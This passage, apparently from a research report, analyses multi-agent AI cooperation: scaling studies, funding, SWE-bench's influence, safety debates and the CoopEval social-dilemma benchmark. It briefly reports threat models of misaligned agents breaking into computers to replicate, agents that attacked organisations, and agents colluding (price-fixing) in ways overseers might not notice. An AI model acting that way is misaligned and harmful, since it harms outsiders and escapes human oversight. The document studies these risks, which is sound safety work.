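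Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, removed this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same computing budget, tools and prompts. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and most of its authors work at Google. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the other three, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods.

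The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives results for each benchmark. The table shows the results for the arrangement with an orchestrator, which is closest to the systems that Anthropic and Moonshot built. The last column is the relative change from a single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent (%) | Change with an orchestrated team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
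| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching the web | 31.8 | +0.2 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9 | −1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | −3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4 | −19.2 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while a second follows regulatory news and a third examines the effect on operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team of agents split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two took hardly any work, and then used much of its budget on messages. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change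 was −0.3 per cent.

With equal computation, an orchestrated team gained almost nothing on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, and agents that debated gained 9.2 per cent. Anthropic reported a 90 per cent gain, but its internal test may contain questions that are easier to divide among agents, so the comparison doesn't show that computation explains the whole gain. It does suggest that companies value teams partly as a convenient way to apply more computation to a problem. Progress from added computation needs little of the skill that Hanabi or Overcooked tests.

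Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team would help. The relevant part is

benefit of more agents = (0.040 − 0.236 · P) · log(1 + n),

where n is the number of agents and P is a single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit falls to zero when P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. Above that score, a single agent leaves too little room for improvement to repay the cost of coordination.

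This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help or hurt in 94 per cent of the combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law. That caution is appropriate because the estimate of 0.040 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which makes the exact crossing point uncertain too. WorkBench is an exception to the rule, as debating agents improved on the single agent by 5.6 per cent even though the single agent already scored 62.9. The researchers also used only 20 tasks for each combination on the two programming benchmarks, and their newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

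If the rule holds, better individual agents will gradually remove the benefit of teamwork on any fixed set of tasks. But developers will also take on harder tasks, where single agents still do badly, so the benefit may move to those tasks instead of disappearing. Either way, companies can most reliably improve their results by improving the individual agent, which they are already trying to do.

Two later studies disagree about larger teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then declines, while token use grows with the square of the team's size. In logical reasoning, adding agents reduced performance from early on, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an old model, fell substantially between one agent and eight.

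*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such declines to agents reading too many of one another's messages. Its system, ScaleMAS, limits this reading and continues to improve up to 128 agents. Instead of being assigned work, agents publish what they find in a shared store and build on what others have published, so if an agent fails, the group loses only that agent's contribution. If this result holds up on other tasks, teams could be much more useful than Kim and colleagues found. But the remedy is a better way to organise messages, and a company trying to reduce its computing bill would have good reason to look for one.

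Crawley and Tanaka raise the possibility that cooperation could matter suddenly instead of gradually. Their mathematical model concerns misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. If the agents work independently, their population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they pool their discoveries, a larger population is more capable, so the population may shrink below a critical size and grow above it. A group could then become dangerous without any improvement in its members, and tests on small groups would not reveal the danger.

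A small improvement in cooperation could therefore have a large effect in the formula if it brought a population past such a threshold. But this result depends on the model's assumptions, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The main version of their model assumes that a group's useful work grows in proportion to its size, which they acknowledge can fail when communication becomes a bottleneck. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this bottleneck is common. The model is a reason to test large groups of agents, but it doesn't provide a value for S.

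### Research money and company money

Cooperation research is tiny compared with the industry it might affect. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, has committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. In June 2026, the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents, with grants of up to $1 million each. ARIA is a British government research agency.

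Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The two sums for cooperation research total at most $25 million, or about 0.003 per cent of the four companies' planned spending.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Much of the capital spending pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and the $25 million leaves out university salaries and other funders. It would be fairer to compare spending on cooperation research with what companies spend on improving agents. Companies don't publish that figure, but it is surely still many times larger. The gap makes it unlikely that cooperation researchers could outpace the companies at something the companies were seriously trying to do, but this reasoning doesn't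 apply to ideas the companies had missed.

The new fund looks for such gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that one actor directs all the agents in most present-day systems. It expects market forces to solve some of the problems that arise when agents have different owners, and the fund is for the rest. For research on those remaining problems, u is higher than for orchestrated teams, but S is probably lower because companies have less to gain from it. Google DeepMind's part in the fund complicates the distinction a little, since a leading developer evidently considers the subject worth supporting.

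### The example of SWE-bench

A benchmark built on a small budget can still have a large effect, as SWE-bench shows. *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago, introduced the benchmark in 2023. It collected 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and the best model tested solved about 2 per cent. A university group could afford to build it because the problems, the correct solutions and most of the tests already existed on GitHub. In 2024, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of the problems that human programmers had checked. Within a few years, announcements of new models routinely included the score. If a cooperation benchmark had the same success, the effort route could matter far more than its budget suggests.

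SWE-bench probably spread because its tasks resembled work that customers would pay for. Running the tests gave an objective result without human judges, and a single percentage was easy to compare and advertise. Initial scores were low, which left room for years of visible progress. The method could also be used for training, since other GitHub projects could supply problems of the same type.

Even so, SWE-bench's counterfactual impact was much smaller than its fame suggests. Companies were already selling programming assistants when it appeared, and they would have needed some way to measure them. Suppose, again hypothetically, that work on coding agents brought general capability forward by a year, that SWE-bench accounts for 20 per cent of that gain, and that there was a 20 per cent chance of no adequate substitute. SWE-bench would then have brought general capability forward by 365 ×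 0.2 × 0.2, or about 15 days. That is 24 times the starting example, and a safety researcher might reasonably consider it a serious harm.

The objection raises the estimate for cooperation benchmarks in proportion to the chance that one of them becomes such a target. If one in fifty did and had an effect of 15 days, while the rest had the starting example's 0.6 days, the average would rise to about 0.9 days. If one in ten did, the average would be about 2 days. Because the effect can differ greatly between benchmarks, it's more useful to ask which of them resemble SWE-bench than to estimate an average.

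Companies would have little commercial reason to build Hanabi or Overcooked benchmarks. Software can score both games automatically, but nobody pays for a better Hanabi player, and specialised agents already play almost perfectly with copies of themselves. Melting Pot's scores are hard to advertise because an agent can get a high one by exploiting other players. ALEM has objective scores and plenty of room for improvement, but it's a survival game, and a company would have to persuade customers that teamwork in the game predicts teamwork in the workplace.

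*CooperBench* is much closer to what industry would have built anyway, with its real software projects, automatic tests and ready-made training tasks. The drop in performance when agents work in pairs, which Stanford HAI publicised, is also a memorable target for improvement. But the benchmark lacks a customer who needs the paired score. As long as one agent or a team with a lead does better, a company has little reason to advertise how well two agents do working as equals.

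The features that help a benchmark spread also make a substitute more likely. A company could want any test based on paid work, with an automatic score and room for improvement, enough to build it. *ParallACT*, which also tests pairs of coding agents, appeared in the same year as *CooperBench*. For such benchmarks, b may be larger and u smaller than for a card game. A plausible effect is a few days, rising to weeks only if leading developers adopt the benchmark as a shared target.

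The new fund's testbeds could resemble SWE-bench more closely than any existing cooperation benchmark does. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites proposals for virtual marketplaces and for workflows that span several organisations. Companies that want their agents to buy, sell and negotiate for customers would care about performance there, and a single agent can't replace the other side of a negotiation. If a testbed also scored results automatically, it could attract the kind of competition that SWE-bench did. Developers would then compete to build agents that bargain hard if the score were based on one side's profit, or agents that reach agreements benefiting both sides if it were based on the joint result.

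## How safety-motivated builders can limit the cost

The builders of a cooperation benchmark choose its scoring rule, its test partners and what to publish with it. These choices affect how much the benchmark reveals about safety and how much it helps developers make agents more capable. Safety researchers disagree about what to choose, partly because they disagree about whether more cooperative machines would make the world safer.

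### Whether more cooperative agents are safer

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten fields by how much they might help prevent AI risks as serious as human extinction. Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10. He thinks its most likely use is to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger society. In his view, the most helpful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting, because that could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But even this work might help machines collude and gradually shut people out.

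Critch also scored how neglected each field was. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 4 out of 10 for 2020 and predicted 0 for 2030, because other learning agents are a useful source of training problems, which is what attracted researchers to hide-and-seek and XLand. If he is right, a safety researcher who enters the field will have little counterfactual impact. He gave it 6 out of 10 for educational value, since people who work on it see firsthand how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. He calls these scores entirely subjective.

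Two other safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, questioned Critch's priorities, disagreeing with him mainly about the relative size of different risks. Christiano said he would rank the fields, including multi-agent reinforcement learning, differently, but he had not thought deeply about the ranking and took no strong position. Shah, who had helped create Overcooked-AI, was much more optimistic than Critch that society's existing ways of governing technology would be adequate.

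Critch believes that companies release a technology once it is reliable enough, so research that improves reliability mostly brings the release forward. One of Christiano's objections, which matters a great deal for benchmarks, suggests that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed. More reliable technology would then also mean more reliable products.

This reasoning was about how well systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, but it also applies to coordination. Suppose a company's agents score 60 for coordination and 70 for speed, and both scores rise by a point a month. A benchmark then helps researchers add 10 points to coordination at once.

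| Company's rule for release | Without the benchmark | With the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination reaches 70 | After 10 months, with coordination at 70 | Immediately, with coordination at 70 |
| Coordination and speed add up to 150 | After 10 months, with coordination at 70 | After 5 months, with coordination at 75 |

Under Critch's rule, the benchmark brings the release forward by ten months, and the released agents are no better at coordinating. Under Christiano's rule, it brings the release forward by five months, and the agents are somewhat better at coordinating. Anthropic released its multi-agent research system even though agents were known to coordinate poorly, which fits Christiano's rule more closely. But the helpers in that system didn't have to coordinate with one another, so the case is ambiguous.

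Dafoe and colleagues want more research on cooperation but share some of Critch's concerns. Cooperation can harm outsiders, as when sellers fix prices or criminals use reputation systems to trade with one another. Many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. For example, an agent that understands its partner's needs also understands that partner's weaknesses. Groups often sustain cooperation by punishing members who break the rules, so researchers may find it hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce.

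Dafoe and colleagues propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually leave people better off. They expect the direct benefits to those who cooperate to outweigh the harm to outsiders in most cases. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they point out that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

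These arguments depend on the gains being widely shared, but progress on a benchmark first benefits whoever has the best models. If AI agents become better at both cooperation and coercion while people do not, nothing offsets the agents' advantage over people.

Hendrycks and Mazeika include cooperative AI among the safety research they recommend, "subject to capabilities externalities constraints". They rate it highly important and neglected, but hard to make progress on. Unlike Critch, they emphasise that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that seeks power. They reject the argument that safety researchers need to advance general capabilities to study future risks. They argue that other researchers will advance capabilities anyway, and that safety researchers can use the results.

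The Cooperative AI Foundation sets a different condition, that cooperative capabilities should advance relative to dual-use ones, such as those useful for deception or for disempowering other agents. A benchmark can meet one condition and fail the other. Training a model to bluff in negotiations might leave its mathematics and programming unchanged, which would satisfy Hendrycks and Mazeika's constraint on general capability but not the foundation's condition. Training coding agents to report their changes accurately might satisfy the foundation but not Hendrycks and Mazeika, because it could make the agents better programmers without making them better at deception. A builder therefore needs to check for gains in both general and dual-use capabilities.

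### Testing the rules instead of the agents

Builders can avoid some of these problems by testing the rules under which agents interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by not cooperating while the others do. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

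Another of the games, the traveller's dilemma, requires more steps of reasoning. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. When both players say $5, either could get $6 by saying $4 instead. The same reasoning applies at $4 and $3, so two selfish players end up with $2 each when they could have had $5. The remaining games are a trust game and a three-player game about contributing to a public good.

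The researchers told every agent to maximize its own points. With no further rules, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. Steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma earns an average of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting immediately earns 3 points and then 1 point in each of the four further rounds expected on average, or 7 in total.
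- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see each new partner's recent record. In one version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved with others.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better whenever the other player delegates too.
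- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that purely selfish players can sustain full cooperation under all four arrangements, as long as another round is likely enough in the repeated games. But universal defection also remains stable, so the proof doesn't establish what actual agents will do.

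The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column simulates a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
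| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition for high earnings made cooperation nearly universal when the rules added repetition, mediation or contracts, but without them it removed what little cooperation there was. Someone designing a marketplace for agents could use this result without making any agent more capable. The result is also closer to what Critch wants, because he includes the design of such rules in a field he scored at 7 out of 10.

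The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, and the margins of error for contracts and mediation overlap. Both clearly did better than reputation. Contracts require someone to enforce the payments, and mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts. The agents' abilities also matter. GPT-4o did much worse than the others under mediation, and in an additional test, contracts did not help it or the small Qwen model coordinate in a stag hunt.

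Tewolde and colleagues call *CoopEval* "dual-purpose" because they also offer it to developers as a measure of cooperative reasoning. This second use shares some problems with Melting Pot's scoring. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers observe was sometimes too nice, earned 0.56. Training a model to earn more on this benchmark might therefore teach it to bargain harder rather than to cooperate better.

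A builder interested mainly in institutions could publish only the group averages. But users would then not learn which models exploit others, and developers would have less reason to pay attention. The results would also need regular updating, because they depend on the mix of models and companies often replace their models.

### A risk sheet for two benchmarks

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, to help researchers assess their own work. Six of its questions compare effects on safety with effects on general capability. They apply to both HanabiRewards, which supplies move ratings for training, and *CoopEval*, which its creators built as a test. The answers below are this report's judgements based on the evidence described so far, not the creators' own.

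| Question | HanabiRewards | *CoopEval* |
|---|---|---|
| How does it improve safety more than general capability? | Hard to show. Training helped in another cooperative game, but nobody measured a safety benefit. | It identifies rules that lead selfish agents to cooperate, without changing the agents. |
| How might it speed up general capability? | Developers can train on the ratings directly. | Developers could use the payoffs to train strategic reasoning. |
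| Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already study? | Yes, game-playing by reinforcement learning. | Mostly no. |
| Does it help research on general goals such as reasoning and planning? | Yes. | Slightly, if developers train on it. |
| Do people's general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Not established. | Not established. |
| Does it improve safety by way of other capabilities? | Yes. Its creators hope to develop general reasoning in a safer setting. | Not when it compares rules, but possibly when it ranks models. |

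HanabiRewards raises more concerns, as expected of a dataset made for training. But the sheet doesn't measure the size of an effect, and the Hanabi experiment suggests that any gain in general capability was small. *CoopEval* also looks safer partly because nobody is known to have trained a model on it, though a developer easily could, since its code is public and its scoring is automatic.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that tests whether agents behave morally, shows how much the answers depend on judgement. To run their experiments faster, the games' developers modified a widely used software library so that a language model could generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributed to general capabilities research, but they leave the box for general goals unticked because other tools already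 offered similar gains in speed.

This counterfactual argument may well be correct, but researchers who fill in the sheet for their own benchmark have an interest in finding such arguments. The sheet for HanabiRewards could likewise state that developers already have plenty of games to train on. An outside reviewer would be a useful check, though the review would take time and the reviewer would need to know what industry is already doing.

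Another question on the sheet is whether the work conflicts strongly with general capability or economic value. If it does, companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt it without regulation. A builder who removes everything commercially useful from a benchmark may therefore reduce both its side effects and its influence on safety.

### The cost of other precautions

**Builders can measure propensity as well as capability.** A team that fails because its agents won't share information needs a different remedy from one whose agents can't plan. Builders can tell these failures apart by automating part of the task, as in the information-sharing experiment with o3, or by changing the incentives, as in *CoopEval*. Doing so multiplies the number of conditions to run and produces results that depend heavily on the instructions. *CoopEval*'s agents defected after being told to maximize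 their own points, so their behaviour shows more about what they do under that instruction than about what they are inclined to do without it.

A propensity score can also mislead developers if it counts all cooperation as good. A better test would include cases where the agent should refuse to cooperate. The builder would then have to decide which kinds of cooperation are legitimate, and others may disagree.

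Builders can report a capability score alongside the cooperation score, either by comparing many models or by scoring the same model separately on solo work and teamwork. Testing dozens of models is expensive. Solo scores cost less, but they come from the same kind of task, so they don't measure gains in unrelated abilities.

Researchers who use the benchmark to test a method should publish the changes in both the safety and general capability scores, even though Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of a ratio between the two. Suppose one method raises safety by 10 points and general capability by 1, while another raises them by 1 and 0.05. The second method has the better ratio, at 20 to 1 against 10 to 1, but it improves safety far less. The ratio is also undefined if capability doesn't change.

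**Builders can hold out the test partners.** The Hanabi challenge with human-like bots keeps its partners private, so the organisers have to maintain a server, and outsiders can't fully inspect the partners or easily find mistakes in them. Public partners are easier to check. *CoopEval* uses public partners and tests every combination of its six models, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 6² = 36 in a two-player game to 6³ = 216 in a three-player game. With ten models, the figures would be 100 and 1,000.

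As with Melting Pot's held-out bots, hidden partners make the scores more trustworthy but do little to limit general capability gains. Builders who hide partners should do so to get accurate measurements.

A builder can **withhold training rewards** by publishing example games and final results without rating each move, or by running the scoring software privately. This makes training harder, but mostly for people with few resources. A language model produced the move ratings in HanabiRewards, and a company with a strong model can produce its own. In Hanabi, the company can also train on the final score, which any copy of the game can calculate.

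Withholding rewards works best when they are expensive to reproduce, such as those based on experts' judgements of long negotiations. Even then, withholding them could prevent academic safety researchers from studying how training changes cooperation. Builders could share the rewards privately with these researchers, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and the data might leak. A benchmark used only for testing also gives developers no direct way to fix the failures it reveals.

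### Agents that already work in groups

A new test may be worth some capability gain because companies already use groups of agents that outsiders have barely tested, and they would not stop if nobody built the test. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked at leaderboards tracking hundreds of benchmarks and found only two about multi-agent systems. If a new test brings general capability forward by a day or less, as the hypothetical estimates suggest for a typical benchmark, even a modest chance of preventing a serious accident could justify it.

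This argument depends on somebody acting on the results. A test that exposes a dangerous failure has little safety value if companies carry on as before, but they may still use it to improve their products. Builders can make action more likely by agreeing in advance with a developer or regulator on what will happen if agents fail. This makes them somewhat less independent, particularly if the developer can influence what counts as a failure.

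Agents that cooperate better may also be better at colluding. The OpenAI agents that attacked other organisations in 2026 might have been less dangerous if they had coordinated worse. Untested groups are therefore a stronger reason to measure cooperation than to train agents to cooperate better.

Better institutions can also support collusion. The arrangements in *CoopEval* help the players in a game, and the paper describes its approach as "morality-agnostic". Suppose two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping prices high. They earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if they compete, so a contract that enforces cooperation raises their combined earnings by 2. If their customers lose 5 as a result, everyone together is worse off by 3, but a benchmark that counts only the sellers' payoffs would record a complete success.

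Builders can include the customers' losses in the score and test whether a human overseer reading the agents' messages would notice the agreement. They can also concentrate on skills that may help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest ways to verify that agents are telling the truth, and commitments that bind several parties rather than let one threaten the rest. But a price-fixing cartel also needs its members to report honestly and keep their agreements, so a benchmark for these skills would still have to count the harm to outsiders.
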